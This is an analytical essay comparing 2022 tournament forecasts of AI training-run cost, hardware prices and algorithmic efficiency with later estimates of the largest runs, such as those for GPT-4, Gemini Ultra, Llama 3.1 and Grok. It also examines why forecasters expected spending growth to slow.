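# What forecasters in 2022 expected of AI training compute, training cost and investment, and what happened

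## The 2022 tournaments and the quantities they asked about

Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that works through a large body of text, images or other data and adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. This computation is called a training run, and the total number of arithmetic operations in it is the model's training compute. Larger runs have generally produced more capable models. Epoch AI estimated in *Training compute of frontier AI models* that the training compute of notable models grew about fourfold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

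The inputs to AI progress are training compute, money, cheaper hardware and more efficient training methods. A developer can get a larger training run by spending more money or waiting for cheaper chips, and better methods get more out of a run of a given size. Benchmark scores, by contrast, measure how finished models perform on fixed sets of problems. Forecasters are interested in inputs partly because some estimates of when very powerful AI might arrive start from them. In a 2020 report written at the foundation Open Philanthropy, for example, Ajeya Cotra estimated a range for the compute needed to train a "transformative" AI system, one that would change the whole economy, and then worked out when a developer could afford it.

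Two forecasting tournaments that began in 2022 collected dated predictions of these inputs. One of them closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people forecast and how they could do it better, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Participants could revise their forecasts until 31 October. Most of the tournament concerned catastrophes from nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and AI, but it also included many shorter-range questions, some of them about AI inputs.

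The Institute recruited superforecasters and experts. Superforecasters have a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, usually about politics and economics and no more than two years ahead. The experts worked on AI, biosecurity, nuclear weapons, climate or existential risk in general. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled their disagreements. On an AI question, a "domain expert" is therefore an AI specialist, while "all experts" also includes the biosecurity, nuclear, climate and general-risk experts.

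The tournament had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, while other accounts reverse the two numbers. The discrepancy hardly matters for AI inputs, because far fewer people answered those questions. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, a post Hadshar wrote jointly with the Institute, reports that 31 or 32 superforecasters answered each of the three relevant questions. Between 14 and 21 experts of all kinds did so, and only five or six AI specialists. In a group of five or six, one person's answer can shift the median considerably, so Hadshar reported the experts as a single group.

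The experts were also unrepresentative of their fields. About 42% of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The dropout rate was 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters, as readers discussing the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out, so the experts who stayed to the end were unusually committed.

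The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how they then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts. Later the organisers brought the two types together so that each could try to persuade the other. All of this happened in writing. Each team wrote a "rationale" summarising its members' arguments, and the Institute's staff condensed all the teams' rationales for each question. Respondents typically spent dozens of hours on the work. One participant recalled needing about ninety minutes for a single opening forecast on pandemics, then waiting more than a week for teammates' comments.

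Tournament organisers usually reward accuracy once the outcomes are known, but nobody will know the answer to a question about 2050 until then. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had already named slow feedback as a reason why standard tournaments suit such subjects badly. The Institute therefore added bonuses for two things it could measure immediately. Participants earned money for rationales that others found persuasive, and for accurate "intersubjective" forecasts, meaning predictions of what the other participants would predict. The second bonus rewarded participants for knowing the group's opinion, which is a good guide to the truth only where the group is well informed.

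In the peer-reviewed account, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views on the main subject, long-run threats.

Sources also differ on the number of questions. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives 59, while the Forecasting Research Institute, in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives 172, of which 38 had known outcomes by mid-2025. The larger number probably comes from counting each date as a separate question, since many of the numbered questions have two or three dates.

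### Five numbers for every quantity

On the questions about inputs, each forecaster gave five values: her 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles. If her 95th percentile for the cost of a training run was $100 million, she thought there was a 95% chance that the true figure would fall below that.

The Institute then took the median across the group at each percentile separately. A group's median forecast is the middle value among its members' 50th percentiles, and its 95th-percentile forecast is the middle value among their 95th percentiles. If three people give 95th percentiles of $50 million, $80 million and $2 billion, the group's figure is $80 million, and it would be the same if the highest were $100 million. An outcome above the group's 95th-percentile forecast is still a serious miss, because at least half the group gave an outcome that high a chance of one in twenty or less.

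Hadshar treats the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile as equivalent to a 90% confidence interval for the median estimate. The range measures how uncertain the typical forecaster was about the outcome, not how much the group's median would have changed with a different group of thirty people.

### Units of computation

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one basic calculation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP measures an amount of computation, while FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second. The two are easy to confuse because writers often write FLOP/s as "FLOPS", with the S standing for "per second". One GFLOPS is one billion operations per second.

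Older writing on AI often measures training compute in petaFLOP/s-days. A petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ operations per second and a day has 86,400 seconds, so that

1 petaFLOP/s-day = 10¹⁵ × 86,400 = 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

A petaFLOP/s-day is an amount of computation, despite the "per second" in its name, just as a kilowatt-hour is an amount of energy. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) estimate in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that training Falcon-180B, a language model that anyone can download, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is roughly 44,000 petaFLOP/s-days.

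### The three XPT questions on inputs

| Question | Wording | End of which years |
|---|---|---|
| 46 | "How much will be spent on compute in the largest AI experiment" | 2024, 2030 and 2050 |
| 47 | "lowest price, in 2021 US dollars, of 1 GFLOPS with a widely-used processor" | 2024, 2030 and 2050 |
| 48 | "By what factor will training efficiency on ImageNet classification have improved over AlexNet" | 2024 and 2030 |

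"Experiment" in Question 46 means a training run. The developer does not have to release or even announce the resulting model, so a secret run counts if it is the largest. A panel of experts decides the answer if no authoritative source exists, which is important because developers rarely publish what their runs cost.

Question 46 is also a running maximum. The answer for a given year is the most that anyone has spent on a single run up to that date, so it can't fall even if AI spending does. Once any run has cost more than a forecast for the end of 2024, that forecast is known to be too low, which is why Hadshar could already assess the 2024 forecasts using figures from 2023. A forecast that is too high can't be shown to be wrong until the closing date.

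Question 47 used the chip's retail price at release. A company that buys tens of thousands of chips may pay much less, and Cotra assumed that large companies get computing two to three times cheaper than the ordinary rental price. The question also covered only the cost of raw speed, so it excluded improvements that help machine learning in particular, such as keeping data closer to the circuits that use it or doing arithmetic at lower precision.

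GFLOPS measures a chip's speed, so converting a price per GFLOPS into FLOP per dollar requires an assumption about how long the chip will run. If a chip costs 10 cents per GFLOPS and runs at full speed for three years, or about 9.5 × 10⁷ seconds, each GFLOPS delivers about 9.5 × 10¹⁶ operations. A dollar buys ten times as many, about 9.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. If the chip runs at half its rated speed, which is closer to practice in AI training, a dollar buys half as much. Anyone who compares the XPT's hardware forecasts with a record in FLOP per dollar makes a conversion like this, and it can account for part of any gap between them.

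Question 48 is the narrowest of the three. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs used to test image-recognition systems, and AlexNet is the neural network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. Training efficiency here means the compute needed to reach AlexNet's accuracy, so a later method that needs a tenth of the compute gives a factor of 10. Hadshar cautions that progress on one well-defined task is likely to be faster than progress on AI in general, because researchers can aim at the task directly. Some of the XPT teams added that the improvements had been sporadic and that the reference source for them was rarely updated. A forecaster could therefore be right about the methods and still miss the published number.

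### Why a second tournament is needed

None of these questions was about training compute itself, whether in FLOP or petaFLOP/s-days. When the Institute compared the XPT forecasts with Cotra's model, it could use forecasts of spending, chip prices and efficiency as inputs. A companion post, *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, made the same kind of comparison for another model of AI timelines, using forecasts of spending and algorithmic progress.

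Multiplying forecast spending by forecast FLOP per dollar gives an implied figure for compute, but the two forecasts do not fit together well. Question 47 used a retail price, whereas developers pay a bulk price, and the median of a product is not generally the product of the medians. Any such figure is a calculation by the Institute or a reader, and no participant forecast it.

Metaculus, a website where anyone can register and make predictions, opened its tournament "Forecasting Our World in Data" in late 2022 and published a report on it in February 2023. The tournament was named after Our World in Data, an online publication that charts long-run statistics on global problems. The tournament collected direct forecasts of training compute and investment in AI from two groups, the public and Metaculus's Pro Forecasters, whom the site picks for their past accuracy. Neither group represents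 AI specialists, so the results can't be used to compare superforecasters with experts, as the XPT's can.

Metaculus had already opened a separate question on training compute in January 2021, *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021). It closed to forecasts in March 2025, and its last answer is due at the end of 2030. As "ever used" in the title indicates, the quantity is a running maximum, like the one in Question 46, but it measures compute instead of money.

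### Three ways to count the cost of a run

Published figures for a model's cost can differ severalfold and all be correct, because they can include different expenses.

The amortised cost of a training run is the share of the hardware's value that the run uses up, plus the cost of energy. Suppose a developer owns 10,000 chips that cost $30,000 each, expects to use them for four years and trains a model on them for 90 days. The chips cost $300 million, and 90 days is about 6% of their working life, so the run uses up about $18 million of hardware. With perhaps $2 million for electricity, the amortised cost is around $20 million.

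Cloud-rental cost is what it would cost to rent the same chip-hours. The run in the example takes 21.6 million chip-hours, which would cost $43 million at $2 an hour, more than twice the amortised figure. (All of these prices are round numbers for illustration.) The rental price covers the owner's profit and the chips' idle time. A developer with its own busy data centre doesn't have to pay for either in the same way.

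Total development cost also includes salaries, data, trial runs and failed runs. Cotra guessed that a whole project might cost two to ten times as much as the compute for its final run.

Question 46 was about money "spent on compute" in one experiment, which rules out total development cost but fits either of the other two measures. It is therefore hard to call a forecast right or wrong when it is within about a factor of two of an outside estimate, unless we know how the estimator calculated the cost.

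### Who keeps the record

Most of the figures for what happened come from Epoch AI. For the data set that Rahman and colleagues published in April 2024, its staff looked for every model trained with more than 10²³ FLOP. They checked benchmark leaderboards, model repositories and company announcements, and ran web searches in fifteen languages besides English. They found 81 such models, and another 86 that might have passed the threshold but lacked confirmed training details.

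When a developer does not report its training compute, researchers usually estimate it in one of two ways. The first uses the size of the model and of its training data. Training a typical language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a piece of one). Falcon-180B has 180 billion parameters and was trained on about 3.5 trillion tokens, so the calculation is 6 × 1.8 × 10¹¹ × 3.5 × 10¹², which gives Epoch's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The second method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the fraction of that speed they achieved in practice. Rahman and colleagues assumed a fraction of 30% to 50% when they converted compute into dollars, and that range alone makes their highest cost estimate 1.7 times the lowest. Using rental prices from December 2023, they estimated that a training run of 10²³ FLOP would cost hundreds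 of thousands of dollars or more.

Training compute is harder to determine for closed models, whose developers don't publish the details. The 2024 data set lists it as unknown for both Claude 3 and the video generator Sora. The RAND Forecasting Initiative, in *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), noted that the exact compute of most leading models is often proprietary, and it used Epoch AI's estimates for its background figures. Nearly all the largest training runs of recent years have produced closed models, so the figures that matter most for judging the forecasts are mostly estimates by outsiders.

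The other regular source is the AI Index, a yearly report from Stanford University. Epoch AI prepared the detailed training cost estimates for the 2024 edition, so that edition is not an independent check on Epoch AI's own cost figures.

Unannounced training runs count for Question 46, but no outside record can include them. Rahman and colleagues wrote that they did not know how many models they had missed for this reason. Cotra guessed in 2020 that the largest unreleased run was already two to eight times the size of the largest published one. The public record is therefore closer to a lower bound than to a central estimate. A forecast below it was too low unless the recorded estimate is badly inflated, but a forecast above it was not necessarily too high.

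## How much the largest training run would cost

### The forecasts

The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the most expensive training run up to the end of 2024 was $35 million. Their 5th- and 95th-percentile forecasts were $10 million and $70 million. The median for all experts was $60 million. According to Hadshar, about two-thirds of these experts specialised in AI or in existential risk generally, and the rest worked in the tournament's other fields.

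Charts in the Institute's tournament report show that the experts started far above the superforecasters and lowered their forecasts over the months of discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs by a smaller amount. Forecasts also differed between teams, and one team settled on a median of only $25 million for 2024.

For 2050, Hadshar gave the forecasts as rates of growth. At the superforecaster median, spending on the largest run would double every 8.4 years between 2024 and 2050. Those 26 years have room for about 3.1 doublings, so the median forecast for 2050 was roughly

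$35 million × 2^(26 ÷ 8.4) ≈ $300 million.

The 95th-percentile forecast started at $70 million and doubled every 6.7 years, reaching just over $1 billion by the middle of the century. The 5th-percentile forecast doubled every 11.2 years and reached about $50 million. The typical superforecaster was therefore 95% confident that nobody would have spent much more than $1 billion on a training run by then.

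The experts' 95th-percentile forecast grew faster than the superforecasters', by 19.5% a year compared with 11%. Over 26 years, a sum grows about 100-fold at 19.5% a year and about 15-fold at 11%. The experts' 5th-percentile forecast grew slightly more slowly than the superforecasters', by 5.7% a year compared with 6.4%.

Question 46 asks for the highest cost up to each date, so a consistent forecaster can't give a lower value for 2030 than for 2024, or a higher one than for 2050. If the same people answer for every date, the group medians follow the same order, so the superforecaster median for 2030 was between the medians for 2024 ($35 million) and 2050 (about $300 million). The tournament report gave arguments for "lower" forecasts, defined as less than $40 million for 2024 and less than $110 million for 2030. The 2024 limit is just above the superforecaster median for that year, so the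 2030 median may have been near $100 million.

### What the runs cost

Cottier, Rahman and colleagues give the most detailed public estimates in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024). They collected 142 hardware prices from 2015 to 2023 and calculated training costs by the two usual methods, amortised cost and cloud rental.

For the amortised cost, they began with the price of a chip and added its share of the server and of the network that links the servers. The server typically multiplies the price by about 1.64 and the network by another 1.23. An A100, the NVIDIA chip that sold for $15,000 in 2020, thus costs about $30,000 once it is in place. They then assumed that this value falls by about 28% a year, because newer chips offer more performance per dollar. The cost of a run then follows from the chip-hours it used:

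amortised hardware cost ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly loss in value in the form the approximation requires (0.14 × ln 10). A chip worth $20,000 at the start of a 90-day run works for 2,160 hours, so the run's share of the chip's cost, excluding electricity, is about $1,600, or 8% of the chip's value.

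The cloud-rental cost depends on the hourly price used. Cottier and colleagues asked cloud companies for quotes and found that customers could negotiate prices well below the advertised rates. They therefore used the discounted rate for a three-year commitment, even though training runs are much shorter. The rental method still gave costs about twice as high on average.

The AI Index also bases its estimates on cloud-rental prices, according to Voronoi's *Google Spends the Most on AI Model Training*. The 2024 edition estimated that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Gemini Ultra $191 million, figures quoted at the time in ZDNET's *Gen AI training costs soar yet risks are poorly measured*. The 2025 edition raised each estimate by $1 million.

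The table below combines Epoch AI's amortised costs, in 2023 dollars, with the AI Index's inflation-adjusted 2025 figures, published in Visual Capitalist's *Charted*. Any remaining inflation difference between the two sets should be a few percent at most.

| Model | Developer | Release | Amortised cost | Cloud-rental cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | $40 million | $79 million |
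| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google DeepMind | December 2023 | $30 million | $192 million |
| Llama 3.1-405B | Meta | July 2024 | $50 million | $170 million |
| Grok-2 | xAI | August 2024 | $30 million | $107 million |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | $500 million | – |

Epoch AI rounds its figures heavily, so ratios between the columns are rough. The rental cost is about twice the amortised cost for GPT-4, around three and a half times for Llama 3.1-405B and Grok-2, and more than six times for Gemini Ultra. The two methods also rank the runs differently. Llama 3.1-405B was the most expensive run as of the end of 2024 by amortised cost, and GPT-4 was second. Gemini Ultra was the most expensive by rental cost, and GPT-4 was the cheapest of the four models released by then.

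Gemini Ultra has the widest gap because Google trained it on its own chips, called TPUs, which it rents out but doesn't sell. Without a purchase price, Cottier and colleagues had to combine two indirect estimates. For the fourth generation of TPU, they estimated $2,200 a chip from manufacturing cost and $12,100 from similar chips on the market, then took the geometric mean, about $5,200. If Google used that generation of chip and the higher price is right, Gemini Ultra's amortised cost would be nearly $70 million instead of $30 million.

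The uncertainty is large for other models too. Cottier and colleagues give a 90% range of 0.3 to 4 times the central estimate for models trained on GPUs (the type of chip NVIDIA sells), and 0.2 to 5 times for models trained on TPUs. The 90% range for GPT-4's amortised cost is therefore $12 million to $160 million.

Cottier and colleagues could check their methods against only two models with independent cost figures, both far smaller than the record runs. OPT-175B cost $1.98 million according to Meta's logbook, at $2,500 an hour for 793.5 hours. Cottier and colleagues estimated $1.5 million with the rental method and $0.7 million with the amortised method. For BLOOM, an open model whose developers had a public grant of €3 million, they calculated from the final run's share of the project's energy use that it cost about $1.2 million. Their rental estimate was about $2 million and their amortised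 estimate less than $1 million. The amortised method was too low both times, although two small runs are weak evidence about a run twenty or more times as expensive.

### The verdict for the end of 2024

| Cost measure | Largest run by the end of 2024 | Multiple of superforecaster median ($35 million) | Multiple of superforecaster 95th percentile ($70 million) | Multiple of all-expert median ($60 million) |
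|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amortised | $50 million | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Cloud-rental | $192 million | 5.5 | 2.7 | 3.2 |

By amortised cost, the superforecasters' median was a little too low, but the outcome fell within their range. By rental cost, their forecast was far too low, since all four models in the earlier table that came out before 2025 cost more than $70 million. The experts' median was closer on both measures. It was slightly above the highest known amortised cost, though a run missing from the public record could have cost more than the experts' median.

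OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, more than two months before the tournament's final deadline for forecasts. The superforecasters' final median for the end of 2024 was $35 million, and OpenAI had probably already spent more than that on this one run. At rental prices, the run's cost had also passed their 95th-percentile forecast. The participants had no good way of knowing this, because OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-4. None of the models in Epoch AI's list that were public by then had an amortised cost above about $4 million. The question did count secret runs, but participants could only have made a general allowance for them.

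The result by amortised cost is less certain than a single figure of $50 million suggests. The calculation here assumes that the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, with the 90% ranges that Cottier and colleagues give, and that these ranges also apply to the two models released after their study. On those assumptions, the chance that Llama 3.1-405B cost more than $70 million is about one in three. But the question was about the largest run, and the chance that at least one of the four models cost more than $70 million is about 65% if their errors were independent and about 33% if all four shared the same error. The estimates share many assumptions, so the true chance is probably between those figures. The same calculation gives a chance of between about 67% and 95% that at least one run cost more than $35 million. On amortised cost, the superforecasters' median was therefore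 probably too low, but the chance that the record fell inside their range is close to even.

Rental cost is probably the fairer measure for judging these forecasts. Cottier and colleagues prefer amortised cost as a guide to what large developers pay, because those developers usually own their hardware or rent it under private agreements. But forecasters start from the costs they have read about. In the team rationales that Hadshar quotes, one team put the cost of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, at $4.6 million, and another put the cost of Google's PaLM at about $10 million. Epoch AI's amortised costs for the two models are $2 million and $3 million. The teams' figures were two to three times as high, which is about the usual gap between rental and amortised cost. A forecast that applies growth to a rental price should be compared with later rental costs.

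How accurate the forecasts look depends heavily on the estimate of GPT-4's cost. Hadshar's 2023 comparison with Epoch AI's timelines model used $60 million as the cost of the largest run, based on what Epoch AI then thought GPT-4 had cost. That equaled the experts' median and was 1.7 times the superforecasters'. Epoch AI's current figure for GPT-4 is $40 million, only 1.1 times the superforecasters' median. Adjusting for inflation could remove even that difference, since US consumer prices rose by roughly 12% between 2021 and 2023, making $40 million in 2023 dollars about $36 million in 2021 dollars. The same adjustment hardly affects the result for rental cost, where the gap is more than fivefold.

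Two other readings of "spent on compute" give much higher figures. Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware used for GPT-4 cost $800 million to buy, about 23 times the superforecaster median. They also estimate that GPT-4's amortised hardware cost rises to $90 million if it includes all trial runs and other computing during development. Neither reading fits a question about a single experiment, and the purchased hardware can also be used to train other models.

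### Runs that straddled the end of 2024

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 3 in February 2025. Tom's Hardware reported a claim that it had used ten times as much computing as Grok-2. Epoch AI's list of training costs has no entry for Grok 3, but the claim allows a rough estimate. Ten times Grok-2's amortised cost is $300 million, and ten times its rental cost is about $1.1 billion. Scaling in this way is reasonable because Epoch AI's estimates for Grok-2 and Grok 4 both work out at around $1 million per 10²⁴ FLOP. The weak point is the claim itself.

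The timing is also uncertain. If Cottier and colleagues didn't know when a run had ended, they assumed it ended 60 days before publication, to leave time for testing and writing. By that rule, xAI finished training Grok 3 in December 2024, so the run counts. But if xAI was in a hurry, it might have tested for less time, and the run could have continued into January.

Even then, xAI could have spent most of the money by the end of December. If the full run had an amortised cost of $300 million, spending would have passed the superforecasters' 95th-percentile forecast once the run was 23% complete. But the wording "by the end of 2024" could refer to either the spending or the completion of the experiment. If unfinished runs count, Grok 3 probably puts the outcome outside the superforecasters' range on both measures. If they don't, the result by amortised cost remains uncertain.

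Other developers may have spent as much in 2024 without appearing in the cost data. Epoch AI's list contains no OpenAI model after GPT-4 and no Anthropic models. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in an April 2024 interview that developers would probably spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. If one of them did, the superforecaster median was too low by a factor of almost 30. Amodei was well placed to know his own company's plans, but he was making a prediction, and Cottier and colleagues noted that it was well ahead of the trend in their data. His prediction is better evidence that large unreleased runs were plausible in 2024 than that anyone completed one at that price.

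Grok 4 came too late to affect the 2024 result. xAI released it in July 2025, so under the 60-day rule its training would have ended in May.

### Whether the Institute has scored the 2024 forecast

The Forecasting Research Institute has not announced a score for the 2024 part of Question 46 in its public summaries. In 2025 it published *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a review of the forecasts whose outcomes were known by the middle of that year. The 38 resolved questions included "AI benchmarks and other AI progress indicators", according to the accompanying summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The summary gives results for three language-model benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, but none for training cost, and it doesn't name the other indicators, so it is unclear whether Question 46 was among the 38.

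The Institute's finding that participants underestimated AI progress doesn't settle whether they underestimated spending. Its average probabilities for the outcomes, 9.7% from superforecasters and 24.6% from domain experts, cover only the four benchmark questions. The clearest assessment of the training cost forecasts bearing the Institute's name is still Hadshar's 2023 post, which called the 2024 forecast "already inaccurate". The post compared the forecasts with Epoch AI's estimates and did not involve the expert panel that the question's rules provide for.

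A panel would first have to choose a cost measure. The outcome was well outside the superforecasters' range if the panel accepted the AI Index's figure of $192 million for Gemini Ultra, but inside it if the panel accepted Epoch AI's figure of $50 million for Llama 3.1-405B. The panel would also need a rule for unfinished runs and a way to learn about secret ones.

### The forecasts for 2030 and 2050

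Grok 4's estimated amortised cost of $500 million passed the superforecasters' median for 2050, which implies $300 million, about 25 years early. It also passed their median for 2030, since that can't have been higher than the one for 2050. If the 2030 median was near $100 million, Gemini Ultra's rental cost had already passed it in December 2023, little more than a year after the tournament closed.

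The experts' forecasts can be firmly judged only for 2030, because Hadshar gives growth rates for the two ends of their range but none for the middle. If their median grew steadily from $60 million at some rate between 5.7% and 19.5% a year, it would be between $84 million and $175 million in 2030. Grok 4 cost well over that. By 2050 the same rates give a median anywhere from about $250 million to $6 billion, so it is unclear whether any training run has already cost more than the experts' median for that year.

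Because Question 46 is a running maximum, a median forecast that the record has already passed will remain too low even if spending later falls. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported a cost of about $6 million for its V3 model. Others dispute that figure, but even if it is correct, it does not change the maximum. Participants who expected costs to level off or fall after 2030 could be right only if costs also stayed low until then.

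Only a correction to the cost estimates could reverse this result. Grok 4's cost is as uncertain as the others, and if the range for GPU-trained models applies to it, it could have been anywhere from $150 million to $2 billion. Under the same assumption about errors as before, there is about a 75% chance that it was above $300 million. The chance that some run has passed that level is higher, since Grok 3 may have cost about as much and the public record leaves out other large runs. A 2030 median of $100 million has almost certainly been passed already, because Epoch AI's estimate would have to be five times too high for Grok 4 to have cost only that much.

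The superforecasters' 95th-percentile forecast for 2050 was just over $1 billion. By amortised cost, no training run in Epoch AI's estimates has reached that figure. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the running maximum of those estimates up to July 2026 and puts it at roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4, still in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The maximum would have to slightly more than double by 2050 to pass the forecast. By rental cost, a training run may already have passed it. Renting the hardware for Grok 4 would have cost about $1 billion at the average ratio that Cottier and colleagues found between the two measures, and about $1.8 billion at the ratio for Grok-2.

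## Why forecasters expected spending to level off

The participants who answered Question 46 expected spending to keep growing, but more slowly over time. Several teams put the cost of the largest published runs at around $10 million in 2022. Growth from there to the superforecasters' median of $35 million at the end of 2024 would be nearly 80% a year. *Language models surprised us*, a 2023 post that Piper co-drafted, gives the two groups' forecasts for 2030 as roughly $100 million to $180 million. If the superforecasters' median was at the bottom of that range, it implies growth of about 19% a year from 2024 to 2030, followed by less than 6% a year until 2050. The forecasters therefore started from too low a figure and also wrongly expected growth to fade.

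Hadshar quotes the written rationales of eight teams, which the Institute identified by number. Team 338 described the main disagreement among its members. Those with lower forecasts multiplied the cost of existing projects by a modest factor. Those with higher forecasts followed Cotra and expected spending to climb quickly towards a limit set by company budgets, the value that AI had already demonstrated, or the share of GDP that countries had spent on past mega-projects. The team's median was among the lower forecasts.

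### Flat costs and tight budgets

Team 337 wrote that training costs had stayed at about $10 million for several years. It put the costs of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program of 2017, and PaLM, Google's language model of 2022, in the same range. Team 341 also thought costs had flattened. The published record supported this view only if the comparison began with AlphaZero. By the teams' own figures, PaLM cost more than twice as much as GPT-3, which was two years older.

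By the time forecasting closed, OpenAI had also finished training GPT-4, which cost about eight times as much to train as PaLM at rental prices. The teams had seen that published costs had leveled off and inferred that spending had too. Cotra had warned in her report that a developer might complete a record training run well before anyone published one of that size.

Team 341 also argued that budgets would limit growth. In 2018 OpenAI had published an analysis in which the compute used in the largest training runs doubled every 3.6 months, or grew about tenfold a year. The team calculated that if this trend continued, a run would cost $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than even the biggest companies could pay. It also noted that actual costs were already far below the trend, which implied a run costing between $200 million and $1.5 billion in 2021.

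Training compute could not keep growing tenfold every year, but it could grow more slowly for a long time. By 2022 a newer analysis with more data had put its doubling time at about six months. Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, each held more than $100 billion in cash at the end of 2019, according to figures in Cotra's report. The cost of a $10 million run could double thirteen times before reaching $100 billion. Even if the cost tripled every year, it would take more than eight years to reach that amount. Company budgets therefore gave forecasters no reason to expect low spending in 2024, and little reason to expect it in 2030.

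Team 336 wrote that "the days of 'easy money' may be over," pointing to cost-cutting at Meta and Google. This was true of the industry in October 2022. Technology shares had fallen heavily, and Cotra had given the downturn as a reason to think a billion-dollar run by 2025 was a little less likely. The cuts deepened after the tournament, when Meta announced 11,000 job losses in November and Alphabet 12,000 in January. Yet Google and Meta trained the two most expensive known runs up to the end of 2024, Gemini Ultra by rental cost and Llama 3.1-405B by amortised cost. A run costing tens of millions of dollars is a small expense for companies of that size, and managers can protect it while cutting elsewhere.

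Some members of Team 340 doubted that the spending made commercial sense. They suggested that researchers had been showing off and that companies might soon start spending more sensibly. Question 46 was only about whether companies would fund the large runs, not whether the runs would pay for themselves.

### Chinchilla and the supply of data

In March 2022 researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a study of how best to divide a fixed amount of compute between a larger model and more training data. They found that developers had been building models too large for the amount of text they used. To demonstrate this, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed an earlier DeepMind model four times its size that had used about the same compute. A common summary is that developers should use about 20 training tokens for each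 parameter.

Team 336 concluded that models with more than about 100 billion parameters would not have enough data, and that developers would therefore build smaller models and use less compute. Teams 340 and 341 also thought that text was running short. The claim can be put in numbers. At six operations per parameter per token, and 20 tokens per parameter, a run with D tokens uses

6 × (D ÷ 20) × D = 0.3 × D² FLOP.

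Under this rule, a model with 100 billion parameters needs 2 trillion training tokens. Training it takes 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about twice as much as Chinchilla took. If developers could never have found more than 2 trillion usable tokens, training runs that followed the rule would have stopped growing at about that size.

Developers found more text than the supposed limit allowed for. Falcon-180B, released less than a year after forecasting closed, was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens and used about three times as much compute as that limit. In the formula, compute grows with the square of the data, so a developer who finds about three times as much text can use ten times the compute. A developer who runs out of text can also repeat it, or accept a less efficient run by building a larger model than the rule recommends.

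The inference that smaller models would mean less compute was also weak. DeepMind's researchers had worked out the best model size for a given amount of compute, which gave developers no reason to use less. If anything, the finding made large training runs better value for money. One writer in Team 340 was also unsure why the data shortage would last, since developers could turn to other material such as video.

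Team 336 predicted that "GPT-4 will likely not be significantly larger than Chinchilla." OpenAI has never confirmed the model's size, and its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) withheld the number of parameters, the hardware and the training compute, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, told Fortune (2023) that competition was the main reason.

The available figures for GPT-4 are unofficial, but they are far above Chinchilla's. *GPT-4*, a page on the website LifeArchitect, cites a report by the news outlet Semafor that the model has 1 trillion parameters, and itself gives 1.76 trillion, which are about 14 and 25 times Chinchilla's count. These ratios overstate the difference in compute, because GPT-4 is reportedly a "mixture of experts", a design in which each token passes through only part of the model. The page also estimates that OpenAI trained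 the model on 16 trillion tokens, perhaps counting repeated text more than once. Even if each of those tokens had passed through only as many parameters as Chinchilla has, training would have needed eleven times Chinchilla's compute.

The prediction was therefore almost certainly wrong, since it could be right only if the lower of the two parameter counts were more than ten times too high. It also concerned a run that had already begun, as the same page dates the start of GPT-4's training to May 2022, a month before the tournament opened.

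### Cheaper computation and short runs

Four of the eight teams expected savings to offset the growth of models. They mentioned cheaper chips, better algorithms and the reuse of trained models. Team 336 thought these savings would make costs plateau, or even fall, after 2030.

Epoch AI estimated that computation per dollar from the best GPUs improved by about a quarter each year, as quoted in Hadshar's *Who's right about inputs to the biological anchors model*. That improvement offsets only a small part of the added cost of a fourfold yearly increase in training compute.

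Better algorithms, by contrast, reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. A developer who is satisfied with last year's performance can use them to save money. DeepSeek's V3 run, which reportedly cost $6 million, is the kind these teams had in mind. But a developer who wants a better model can use them in a larger run and spend as much as before, or more. Because Question 46 was about a maximum, the savings argument would have held only if every rich developer had chosen to save money.

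Team 340 considered a shift to modular systems, in which developers train many parts separately. Total spending could then rise a great deal while each run stayed small. Such a shift would have kept the answer to Question 46 low, but the cost of the largest single runs kept rising through 2025.

The same team wrote that people seemed to agree it was foolish to train a model for longer than a few months, and wondered whether this limited cost. The advice is sensible, because better chips and methods may arrive during a long run. OpenAI appears to have followed it, if the LifeArchitect dates of May to August 2022 are right. But a time limit caps the cost of a run only if something also limits the number of chips. The team recognised this and suggested that the size of data centres might do so.

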